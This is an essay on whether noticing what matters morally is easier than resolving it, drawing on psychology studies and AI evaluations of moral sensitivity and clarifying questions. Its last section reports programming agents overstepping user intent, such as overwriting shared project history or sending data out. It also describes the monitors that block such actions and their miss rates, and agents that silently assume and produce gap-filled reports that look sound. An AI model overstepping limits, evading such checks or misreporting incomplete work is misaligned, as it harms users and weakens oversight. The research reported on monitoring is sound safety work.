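If the daughter opened the shoebox herself, she would probably feel something before she decided what to do with the letters. Appraisal theories of emotion treat this as the usual order. They hold that an emotion starts with an appraisal, a quick assessment of what a situation means for the person in it. *Evidence of emotion-antecedent appraisal checks in electroencephalography and facial electromyography* describes one such theory, Klaus Scherer's component process model, in which people make four checks in a fixed order. They first check whether an event is relevant to them, for example because it is new or bears on their goals. Then they assess its implications, then how well they could cope with them, and only then how the event compares with their self-image and the norms they accept.

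Brain recordings suggest that the first check is fast. According to *Mapping EEG Metrics to Human Affective and Cognitive Models*, the brain responds differently to emotional and neutral material within 100 to 150 milliseconds, before people are aware of the difference. *Temporal Unfolding of Micro-valences in Facial Expression* reports that studies of facial muscles have largely confirmed the predicted order, in which people react to whether something is pleasant in itself before they react to whether it helps or hinders their goals. The timing varied between studies, though, and *The CODA Model* describes a version of appraisal theory in which the checks run in parallel and influence one another.

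The relevance check compares an event with concerns the person already has. *Understanding the Relationship Between the Big Five Personality Traits* describes appraisal as weighing a situation against a person's well-being and goals. The daughter might react to the hair clip in a fraction of a second because she has known her mother's wedding photograph all her life. A removal man would feel nothing, even if his brain worked just as fast. Her speed suggests that detection takes little computation for someone who has the relevant concerns, but it doesn't show that a detector could work without information about those concerns.

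Moral problems may also take longer to notice than personal ones. In Scherer's model, the comparison with norms comes last, after the person has worked out the implications. The brain recordings concern emotional material, and reacting to a frightening picture is different from recognizing an injustice. *Spatiotemporal pattern of appraising social and emotional relevance* reports that an early brain response differed between pictures with and without social content, but it calls the order in which the brain processes such features an open question.

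### Seeing that something is there and seeing what it is

Vision researchers have studied a simpler version of the question, whether people see that an object is there before they see what it is. In 2005 Kalanit Grill-Spector and Nancy Kanwisher briefly showed people pictures. *Intelligent action guidance and the use of mixed representational formats* describes their three tasks. People had to tell a picture of an object from visual noise in the first, recognize a broad category, such as a car, in the second, and recognize something more specific, such as a Jeep, in the third. Even when the pictures appeared for only 17 milliseconds, people did well on the first two tasks, and about equally well on both. They were slower and much less accurate on the third.

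If people always detected an object before categorizing it, some exposures should have been long enough for detection but too short for categorization. Mack and colleagues later found such a gap in a 2008 study. When they degraded the pictures, people became worse at categorizing objects than at detecting them, according to *Object Localization Does Not Imply Awareness of Object Category*. *Object Recognition at Higher Regions of the Ventral Visual Stream* cites work by Neri and Heeger that places detection about 100 milliseconds before identification.

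Detection seems to have a clear advantage mainly when the view is poor. In a dim attic, the daughter might see something in the corner without knowing what it was. In good light, she would see at once that the shoebox held letters, but would need longer to see that they came from Ruth. However, these experiments tested whether people could tell an object from its background, while the assistant can see every object in the house clearly and has trouble telling which ones matter.

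### Noticing as a separate skill

McDowell compared virtue to perception, and the psychologist James Rest gave researchers a way to test whether people notice moral problems. *Learning ethical sensitivity through authentic legal experience* uses Rest's four-component model to distinguish ethical sensitivity, judgment, intent and behavior. Ethical (or moral) sensitivity means recognizing that a situation has morally relevant features, such as a person one might harm. Judgment means working out what would be right. People have to notice a moral problem before they can judge what to do about it, but skill at one doesn't guarantee skill at the other.

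Many tests of moral judgment don't measure sensitivity because they tell people what the problem is. *Beyond cognitive measures* describes one of them, the second version of the Defining Issues Test. People read six dilemmas, and for each one they choose an action from a list and rank a set of reasons by importance. Someone who would overlook all six problems in real life could still get a high score.

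To test whether people notice a moral problem, researchers have to avoid pointing it out. In the 1980s, Muriel Bebeau, Rest and colleagues played recorded conversations between dentists and patients to dental students and asked them to respond as the dentist. Raters scored whether each response showed that the student had recognized the ethical issues. These scores correlated only modestly with scores on the Defining Issues Test, so the students who reasoned best about ethical issues were not reliably the best at noticing them.

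This is good evidence that noticing and resolving are different skills, but it doesn't show which is easier. The two tests use different scales, so a student who scores 60 on both may not be equally good at both. *Beyond cognitive measures* mentions several studies suggesting that medical training may make students less sensitive to moral dilemmas. If so, people can lose some of their ability to notice moral problems while they get better at their jobs.

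### Looking straight at a gorilla

People can fail to notice something unexpected but fully visible when they are paying attention to something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews a well-known example in which Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, which are abnormal growths. The last set of scans contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists missed it, though eye tracking showed that more than half of those twenty had looked directly at it.

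Radiologists also miss things that matter to patients. In another study, 50 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules. The final scan also showed a large breast mass, which 33 of them failed to report, and swollen lymph nodes, which 15 failed to report. Noticing the mass was harder than knowing what to do about it, since a radiologist who had noticed it would hardly have needed to think about whether to mention it.

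People notice much more when they know what to look for. Hults and colleagues describe a study of brain scans from 60 patients with known lesions. Radiologists who read the scans in the routine way missed lesions in 21 of the patients. Two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 patients, so they missed an average of 4.5. According to *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, radiologists who catch problems outside the purpose of a scan usually do so because they have learned which problems to look for, and they may have search strategies for finding them.

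Expertise helps people notice problems in some cases but not in others. In a simulated traffic stop, about 58% of police trainees missed a gun on the dashboard, compared with 33% of experienced officers. But when medical students and anesthesiologists watched a video of an operation, 83% of the students noticed the patient's head move, compared with 42% of the anesthesiologists. The anesthesiologists may have been concentrating on the heart and breathing, their usual responsibility. A professional house clearer might likewise spot a valuable clock sooner than a hair clip.

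Hults and colleagues warn that many of the medical studies were small and that some may not have measured inattentional blindness in the strict sense. For example, participants who have spotted one oddity may start looking for others. This matters for explaining the errors, but a missed tumor is just as bad for the patient whatever caused the radiologist to miss it.

Some people who say they noticed nothing have taken in part of what they saw. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with about 25,000 people, each of whom had one surprise trial. In the first experiment, people judged which arm of a cross was longer, and on the fourth trial a red line also appeared to the left or right. Afterwards, 28.6% said they had noticed nothing unusual. When the researchers told them about the line and asked which side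 it had been on, 63.6% of this group answered correctly. Guessing alone would give 50%, so this result is what we would expect if about 27% of them knew the answer and the rest guessed.

Nartker and colleagues also asked people who were shown no extra line whether they had noticed anything unusual. Very few said yes, which suggests that people wait for fairly strong evidence before they report something. So people failed to report the line partly because their threshold for reporting was high, and a specific question could recover information that a general one had missed. But the researchers could ask about the line only because they already knew it was there.

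### Ten students in a hurry

Someone who ignores a moral problem may not have noticed it, or may have noticed it and decided not to act. Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, studied 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary who had to walk to another building to record a short talk. Some would talk about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveler helps a robbery victim after a priest and another religious official have passed by. The others would talk about jobs for seminary graduates. An assistant told some students that they were late, told others to go straight over, and told the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed twice and groaned.

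Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered help, either directly or by telling someone about the man. So did 45% of those told to go straight over and 10% of those told they were late. The topic of the talk made less difference. Of the students going to talk about the parable, 53% helped, compared with 29% of the others. That difference wasn't statistically significant, although 40 people are too few to rule out a real effect. Several students on their way to talk about the Good Samaritan stepped over the man.

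Darley and Batson gave each student a score from 0 to 5. A student who failed to notice that the man might need help scored 0, and one who noticed but offered no help scored 1. Higher scores meant more help. They published averages rather than the number of students with each score, but the averages allow a rough split for the ten students who were told they were late:

- The four who were going to talk about the parable averaged 1, so their scores added up to 4.
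- The six who were going to talk about jobs averaged 0.5, so their scores added up to 3.
- Only one of the ten helped, and that student scored at least 2.

These numbers fit only if three to five of the nine people who didn't help scored 1, meaning they noticed the problem and walked on, and the other four to six scored 0, meaning they missed it. Nine people are too few to establish a general rate, but both kinds of failure clearly occurred.

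In interviews afterwards, almost all the hurried students mentioned the man as someone who might have needed help, but many apparently hadn't worked this out while they were near him. Darley and Batson conclude that under time pressure these students didn't see the scene as calling for an ethical decision. They had seen the man in the doorway but had not yet recognized that he was in trouble. Once they recognized this, they would probably have had little doubt that somebody should check on him, so noticing the problem was harder for them than resolving it.

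Other students seemed anxious after passing the man, and Darley and Batson think these students had decided not to stop. They were hurrying because an experimenter was relying on them, so stopping would have meant letting the experimenter down. They noticed the problem easily enough but had trouble resolving it, or resolved it badly.

### Does recognizing a mistake take the same skill as avoiding it?

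The hurried students only had to notice someone else's trouble, but people who have made a mistake themselves may lack the skill they need to see it. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) argue that doing something well often takes the same skills as judging how well it was done. For example, the knowledge of grammar that lets someone write a correct sentence also lets them recognize one. If values worked this way, an assistant that was bad at working out what the daughter wanted would also be bad at noticing that it had got her wishes wrong.

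In their first study, Kruger and Dunning asked 65 Cornell students to rate how funny 30 jokes were, then compared the ratings with those of professional comedians. The quarter of the students who agreed least with the comedians ranked at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 58th. The top quarter slightly underestimated themselves. In a later study, students who were weak at grammar also graded other students' grammar less accurately. That result bears more directly on the claim about shared skills, because students have no reason to flatter themselves when grading someone else's work.

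Critics point out that the pattern in self-ratings can arise even if everyone has equally good insight. Suppose every student guesses that they are at the 65th percentile. Those at the 12th percentile will overestimate themselves by 53 points, and those at the 88th will underestimate themselves by 23. Luck exaggerates the pattern. Some people with very low scores were unlucky with the questions, so their estimates look too high even if they judged their usual ability correctly. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022) also explain the pattern in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*.

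McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) tried to separate these explanations in *Skill and self-knowledge*. They gave 151 current and former university students 48 visual puzzles to measure their skill. The participants then attempted 90 more and rated their confidence in each answer. Using separate sets prevented a lucky or unlucky score from affecting both measurements. As expected, the least skilled participants overestimated their overall performance the most. But they were less confident on individual puzzles than the skilled participants, and the researchers attributed their overestimation to their low scores rather than to poor insight.

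Researchers still disagree about whether the effect is real:

- Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure (2025), in *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, report finding it in a British study that followed people from birth, using 18 tests taken between the ages of 5 and 16.
- *Unattractive people are unaware of their (un)attractiveness* defends the original account, arguing that two of Kruger and Dunning's own studies and some later research count against a purely statistical explanation.
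- *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* reached the negative conclusion in its title.
- Dawson and de Meza (2026), in *Talking the talk, not walking the walk*, propose that overconfidence evolved as a signal of real ability. The University of Bath's *New research turns the Dunning-Kruger effect on its head* reports that when they corrected for the statistical problems, the most able people were the most overconfident.

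The popular idea that the least competent people are the most sure of themselves is therefore in serious doubt. The weaker claim that matters for detection has survived. In the experiment by McIntosh and colleagues, students who were worse at the puzzles were also worse at telling which of their answers were right, with a correlation of about 0.67 between the two abilities. McIntosh and colleagues don't find this surprising, because someone who lacks the information to find the right answer also lacks what they need to tell whether their answer is right. They found no sign that the weaker students made poorer use of the information they had.

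That explanation applies to people who judge their own answers without learning anything new. The diner who finds the soup too salty has learned something by tasting it that might not have been clear from the recipe. Similarly, an assistant that has put the chipped mug on the wrong pile could learn of its mistake from the daughter's face, even if it couldn't have recognized the mistake from what it already knew. It can't learn from her reaction to things she never sees.

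### Wrongs that whole societies accepted

When some people miss a moral problem, others can point it out, unless nearly everyone around them misses it too. The philosopher Evan Williams thinks this has been normal. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), he argues that our own society is probably committing a moral catastrophe without knowing it, which he defines as serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of a society share responsibility.

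One argument is an induction from past societies. Nearly every one that Williams can think of practiced severe discrimination, fought unnecessary wars or tortured prisoners, and many of the people involved sincerely believed they were doing right. The Romans thought themselves civilized because they had abolished human sacrifice, but they still crucified people and kept slaves. Our confidence in our own values therefore doesn't show that they are right.

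Williams's other argument starts from the number of ways a society could go wrong. Suppose we are 95% sure that each of 15 practices is not a catastrophe, and that these judgments are independent. The chance that we are right about all of them is 0.95 to the fifteenth power, or about 46%. So it is more likely than not that at least one of the practices is a catastrophe, even though we have good reason to be confident that any given one is not.

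A natural reply is that somebody usually did notice. Enslaved people did not need a moral theory to object to slavery, and many risked their lives to escape it. Aristotle defended slavery, but reported that others thought it unjust and contrary to nature. In 1688 four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, signed a protest against it. Williams allows that some wrongdoers probably saw the contradictions in their own values. One of Williams's examples also supports the reply. In 1861 the United States Congress passed a constitutional amendment, which was never ratified, to stop the federal government from ever abolishing slavery. Those who proposed it must have known that other people wanted slavery abolished.

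By then, slavery's defenders resembled the seminarians who saw the man and kept walking, though they had far more to gain from doing so. Their society had noticed the moral question but had not acted on the right answer. The historical record is therefore better evidence that people resist or dismiss moral problems than that they can't detect them. It also suggests that the people a practice harms are often the best at noticing what is wrong with it, and that asking only those who benefit is a poor way to find out. In the house, the assistant can ask only the daughter, but Ruth, if she is still alive, may also care what happens to her letters.

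Most of the possible catastrophes on Williams's own list are questions that people already argue about, such as abortion, killing animals for food, the number of people in prison and how much rich countries owe the poor. Williams notes that on several of them we could be making a terrible mistake in either direction, for example by punishing criminals too harshly or too leniently. People have noticed these problems but failed to agree on answers, often for generations, which is the best evidence in this debate that moral questions are easier to notice than to resolve.

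Any list of known controversies makes noticing moral problems look easier than it is, because it leaves out the problems that nobody has noticed. Williams describes a possibility that very few people would have thought of, though it is easy to understand once explained. We assume that the thick bundle of nerve fibers connecting the two halves of the human brain helps them produce a single mind, but it might instead let a conscious mind in one half give orders to a second mind in the other. In that case, the United States would have about 300 million slaves, one in each person's head, and they would have no way to complain.

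## Do AI systems notice when something people care about is at stake?

Unlike Bebeau and Rest's test for dental students, most tests of AI systems point out the ethical problem. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that the vast majority used scenarios that highlight the morally relevant features. In a typical scenario, Emma reviews technology for a large audience. A company sends her a product that she finds "potentially harmful to users", and she must either criticize it in public or stay silent to protect her relationship with the company. The scenario's writer had already selected the harm and the relationship as relevant and left out irrelevant details, such as the product's color.

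### Three thin children

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared how language models handle scenarios like Emma's with how they handle messier ones. For each scenario, a model listed up to five morally relevant features, divided 100 points among them by importance, explained why each mattered, recommended an action and said what other information would help. Members of the public answered the same questions.

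Other members of the public then read pairs of answers and chose the better one on each of these five skills. The first experiment used 12 published scenarios and 590 assessors, and the second used 12 new scenarios and 586 assessors. The researchers turned the choices into scores with the same formula that reward models use, setting the public's answers to 0. A score of 0.33 means an assessor would prefer the model's answer to the human one about 58% of the time, and a score of −0.35 means about 41%.

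For the new scenarios, the researchers removed morally loaded words and added irrelevant details. In one, a man called Ethan visits a house to see whether the family could adopt a cat. It has rained recently, a train goes by and dogs are barking. The parents' clothes are worn, boxes and bags cover the floors, and the three children are thin and try to hug him. Ethan tells the shelter that the home is unsuitable for a cat. His boss tells him not to talk to anyone else about what he saw. The scenario ends with a question about what Ethan should do next, with no mention that the children may need help.

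The table gives the scores for picking out the relevant features. "Same" means that the difference from the public's answers was not statistically significant.

| Model | Published scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.33 | Same |
| o1 | +0.24 | Same |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.17 | −0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +0.14 | −0.35 |
| Llama 3.3 | Same | Same |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Same | −0.21 |

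On the published scenarios, no model did significantly worse than the public at any of the five skills. On the new scenarios, three models did worse at picking out what mattered, and Claude and Gemini also did worse at judging how much each feature mattered. But no model did worse at giving reasons or reaching conclusions, and Gemini did better than the public at identifying what further information would help.

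Here, models kept up with people at reaching conclusions but fell behind at noticing, the opposite of what we would expect if noticing were the easier part. However, the scores only compare models with people, so a model could find noticing easier than concluding and still show this pattern if people find noticing easier still. The assessors also judged whether an answer combined its own reasons into a clear conclusion, not whether the conclusion was right, so a model that overlooked the children could still score well for a clear conclusion about the cat.

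The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models because the researchers used each model's first answer but picked the best of four to six people's answers to each published scenario. Assessors may also have reacted to the models' writing style. Models may have seen the published scenarios during training, so some of the drop on the new ones could come from lost familiarity instead of the added clutter.

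The second experiment also included answers from professional moral philosophers, which scored no better than the public's on any skill. Ordinary people may be just as good at this, or the assessors may not have recognized expertise. The experiment made 35 comparisons against the public, and one or two would look significant by chance, so DeepSeek's −0.14 is much weaker evidence than Claude's −0.35. Kilov and colleagues published the final version in July 2026, but the models they tested date from early 2025 or before.

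### Adding clutter to a thousand cases

Newer models seem to handle clutter better. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, tested eight of them, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on MORPH-1K, a set of 1,000 cases. They didn't want to rely on human judges, because many online survey takers now use AI to write their answers. They didn't want AI judges either, because a judge would need the ability the test was meant to measure.

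To avoid judging the answers, researchers asked each model to list every morally relevant feature of a case, then added something irrelevant and asked again. The addition could be a short emotional or neutral story before the case, extra details within the case, or an unrelated chat. A model that can tell what matters should give much the same list both times.

To compare the lists, the researchers used a program that turns text into a series of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each feature on one list, they found the closest match on the other, then averaged the similarities. A score of 1 would mean a perfect match. The eight models averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, while lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model. A much smaller and older model sometimes scored no better than its baseline for unrelated cases, which suggests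 that the measure can detect when a model fails.

Stability doesn't show that the lists were right, though. A model that answered every case with "consider everyone's rights and well-being" would be stable without having noticed anything. A model that overlooked the same consideration with and without clutter would also be stable. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge this, calling stability "necessary but not sufficient", and rely on earlier studies for evidence that models do well on cases without clutter.

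An average can also hide the loss of a single important feature. Suppose a model lists ten features of Ethan's visit, but after the researchers add clutter, it omits the only one about the children. If the other nine still match at 0.88 and the missing one's closest match scores 0.60, the average is 0.85, well within the range the researchers reported. These numbers are invented, but the clutter did change how many features the models listed in most comparisons. The researchers think this mostly reflects how finely a model divides the same content, but they can't rule out that some moral content changed.

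MORPH-1K also kept the clear moral cues that the earlier study had removed. Its designers scored each case with a dictionary of moral words and favored those with the clearest moral content. Ethan's visit, with its worn clothes and barking dogs, would probably not have qualified. So the results suggest that current models can ignore distractions around a clearly marked moral problem, but they are weaker evidence about whether models would notice an unmarked one.

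A model that is good at noticing should also respond when something that matters does change. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, took dilemmas such as whether to kill a gang leader to save hostages and changed one aspect of each, for example by making the hostages the decision-maker's own family. Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the moral rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. A survey of 132 people found a similar shift, but people reacted most strongly to family ties, by about 12 points, while most models reacted most strongly to an explicit statement of the benefits.

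GPT-4o Mini matched people's answers on 65% of the original dilemmas, but when a stranger became a relative, the shifts in its answers correlated with the shifts in theirs at only 0.28. The survey covered just 20 dilemmas, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, a system that responds weakly to family ties would be at a serious disadvantage in the house, where the hair clip matters only because of who wore it.

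### Finding what is relevant and deciding what follows

Few studies measure detection and resolution in the same system. In *Value Kaleidoscope*, an early study that comes close, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained a language model to judge whether a value is relevant to a situation and, as a separate task, whether it supports or opposes the action. If someone lies to protect a friend's feelings, honesty is relevant and opposes the lie, the friend's well-being is relevant and supports it, and economic well-being is irrelevant. Judging relevance is a kind of detection. Judging support or opposition is only part of resolution, because it doesn't settle which value should take priority.

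People agreed with the 3-billion-parameter version about 92% of the time on whether a value supported or opposed an action. But its relevance scores correlated at only 0.30 with the share of people who thought a value was relevant, and the largest version did slightly worse, at 0.25. Judging whether a value was relevant seems to have been much harder for this system than judging whether it supported or opposed an action.

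The training data may explain much of the difference. The researchers had GPT-4 list values for each situation. They counted the listed values as relevant and values taken from other situations' lists as irrelevant. The model therefore learned to predict what GPT-4 would mention, which isn't quite the same as what people find relevant. The two results are also on different scales, so 92% and 0.30 don't show how much harder one task was.

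Sorensen and colleagues also asked people to add any values GPT-4 had missed, and got suggestions only 0.35% of the time. The lists may have been nearly complete, but people may also find it hard to notice what is missing from a sensible list, as the models did when reviewing answer keys with missing entries.

A later test, *MoReBench* (2025), measures the two abilities on more similar scales. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote more than 23,000 criteria for judging how well a model reasons about 1,000 dilemmas. A model meets some criteria by identifying a particular consideration, and others by explaining how competing considerations fit together. The 14 models tested met an average of 52.7% of the criteria for identifying considerations and 47.9% of those for combining them, and every model did better at identifying.

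The claim that noticing a problem is easier than solving it predicts this order, but the gap is only about five points, and the experts may have written harder criteria for combining considerations. The models also satisfied 81.1% of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice, so they often gave harmless advice while leaving out nearly half of what the experts thought relevant. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash discussed a dilemma about using AI in mental health care without considering the patients.

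The scores are based on the models' written reasoning, and for some models the researchers could see only a summary of it. A model may have taken the patients into account without writing it down. These models are also more than a year old.

Another early system shows how closely the two abilities can depend on each other. Delphi was a model that gave moral verdicts on short descriptions of actions. *ClarifyDelphi*, by Valentina Pyatkin and colleagues (2023), trained a second model to ask questions before Delphi gave its verdict. If someone says only that they lied to a friend, for example, a sensible judge would want to know why. For each possible question, the system generated one answer that would make the action look better and one that would make it look worse. Delphi then judged the action with each answer added, and training rewarded the questions for which the two verdicts differed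 most.

This is a good way to find out which missing facts matter, and it resembles looking for cases where hypotheses disagree. But it works only because Delphi can already give a verdict on each version. Since the system needed those verdicts to detect a problem, detecting one couldn't have required less knowledge of values than resolving it.

### When nobody asks what matters

The models in the 2025 study were told in their instructions that the questions would be about the "moral aspects" of a story. An assistant with forty errands gets no such hint and has to notice, while doing an errand, that it raises a question about values.

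In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested how research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations, handle incomplete questions. They first examined how three junior researchers had rephrased their questions to such an agent. The original questions often lacked a limit such as a time or place, a precise technical term, or a preference about the answer. Wen and colleagues then removed these kinds of details from standard test questions and gave the edited questions to three agents. The instructions did not warn the agents that a question might be incomplete.

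The agents most often answered without any sign of having noticed the gap. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on instead of asking. Their reports covered less of what the full question required, but the citations supported the reports' claims about as well as before, so a reader would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

In three of the four conditions, the quality of the reports fell further when the agents stated an assumption than when they showed no sign of noticing a gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may mostly notice the larger gaps, where a guess is more likely to be wrong. If so, asking would have been better. The researchers could only classify what the agents wrote, so they would have counted an agent that noticed a gap and said nothing as unaware. Such cases may be fairly common, since Su and Cardie report in *Knowing but not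 showing* (2026) that language models recognize ambiguity but rarely ask about it.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes how a model can settle by itself on one meaning of a word that has several legitimate ones. In 2023 an Iowa school district had to remove library books that depicted "sex acts", and it used ChatGPT to screen the catalogue instead of reviewing each book. If the daughter tells the assistant to keep "anything sentimental", it could apply its own idea of what is sentimental to all 1,200 things, and she would never learn that the word could have been read differently.

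Agents also seem better at asking about what they need than about what they might damage. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates how much agents would gain from receiving the information they ask for. Estimated task completion rose by about 15 percentage points when the goal was unclear or missing, but estimated compliance with constraints rose by only 4.5 points when a constraint was unclear or missing. This is likely because an agent without a goal gets stuck, while one that doesn't know about a constraint can finish the job without noticing anything wrong. If the daughter forgets to say which house to clear, the assistant can't begin, but it can clear the house without ever learning that nobody should open her mother's sewing box.

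When agents ask questions, some ask too much and others too little. *LHAW* (2026) removed information from long tasks and let agents question a simulated user. Among trials where the agent asked anything, GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38%, and Gemini models asked too little in 31%. Across all models, agents asked too little in 26% of trials, but in 48% of trials where they failed the task.

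Training can improve AI systems' judgment about when to ask questions. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent, trained to ask useful questions, that asks one before answering 85.6% of vague instructions. On a mixture of vague and clear instructions, it correctly decides whether to ask in about 84% of cases. Other methods can ask roughly as often but be much less accurate, so a high rate of asking doesn't by itself show good judgment.

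An instruction can be completely clear and still put something important at risk. Suppose an agent is told to cancel the phone contract of a man who has died. The instruction includes everything the agent needs to carry it out, so an agent that has only learned to recognize vague instructions would have no reason to stop before the phone company deletes the man's voicemail greeting.

### Which actions need the user's approval?

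Developers of programming agents have built detectors for this kind of side effect. In auto mode, Anthropic's Claude Code doesn't ask the user to approve every command. A second model checks the riskier actions and blocks any that look dangerous and that the user hasn't authorized. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an early version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions. It also missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

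Those 52 cases are some of the best available evidence about the difference between answering a question and noticing something unprompted. In each, an agent working on a task tried to do something its user didn't want. A model that was asked directly whether to block the action caught about 43 of the 52. These may not all have been failures to notice, since the agent may sometimes have seen the risk and gone ahead anyway. But the comparison suggests that developers can catch much of what an agent overlooks by asking another model whether to block each action.

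The checking model gets its general idea of what matters from more than twenty rules that people wrote, which cover actions such as permanently destroying data, sending private information elsewhere and bypassing a safety check. It learns about the particular user only from that user's messages.

The checker doesn't receive the agent's explanations of its actions. When Anthropic included these explanations and the results of earlier actions, the checker did worse, perhaps because it was influenced by how the agent described its actions.

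In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker recognized the danger that a command would delete or overwrite something, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might say "Clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of changes to a program, and the agent might then try to overwrite the project's shared history, which the user hadn't mentioned. In these cases, noticing that something important was at stake was easier than working out what the user wanted.

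Anthropic also tried a version that saw only the agent's commands, not the user's messages. It missed the fewest dangerous actions of any version, but it blocked things that users had plainly requested. So the checker could recognize danger without knowing anything about the user, and needed the user's messages mainly to tell which dangerous actions were acceptable. This directly supports the idea that detecting a problem takes less information about the principal than resolving it does, at least for the kinds of harm the rules describe.

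In Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, the testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode's checker blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, and testers refused only six that it had allowed. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than with their own files. Most of them could presumably have said that a command was dangerous if asked to look at it closely.

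OpenAI has a similar checker for its programming agent, Codex. According to OpenAI, it approves 99.1% of the actions that reach it, and 99.93% of all actions go ahead. These figures put an upper limit on the false alarm rate but don't give the rate itself, because some of the refusals must have been correct. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) repeats OpenAI's figure that the checker caught 90.3% of cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions.

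That figure comes from artificial cases, which may be easier than real ones. Anthropic's early version missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside the company and 17% of the real cases, although the two sets involved different kinds of action. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test in which auto mode missed most of the actions it should have blocked.

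If a similar checker reviewed the assistant's forty errands, it might well recognize that cancelling the phone contract would permanently delete the greeting. But the daughter asked the assistant to cancel the contract, so the checker could make the same mistake as with "Clean up the PR" and conclude that she had agreed to lose the recording.
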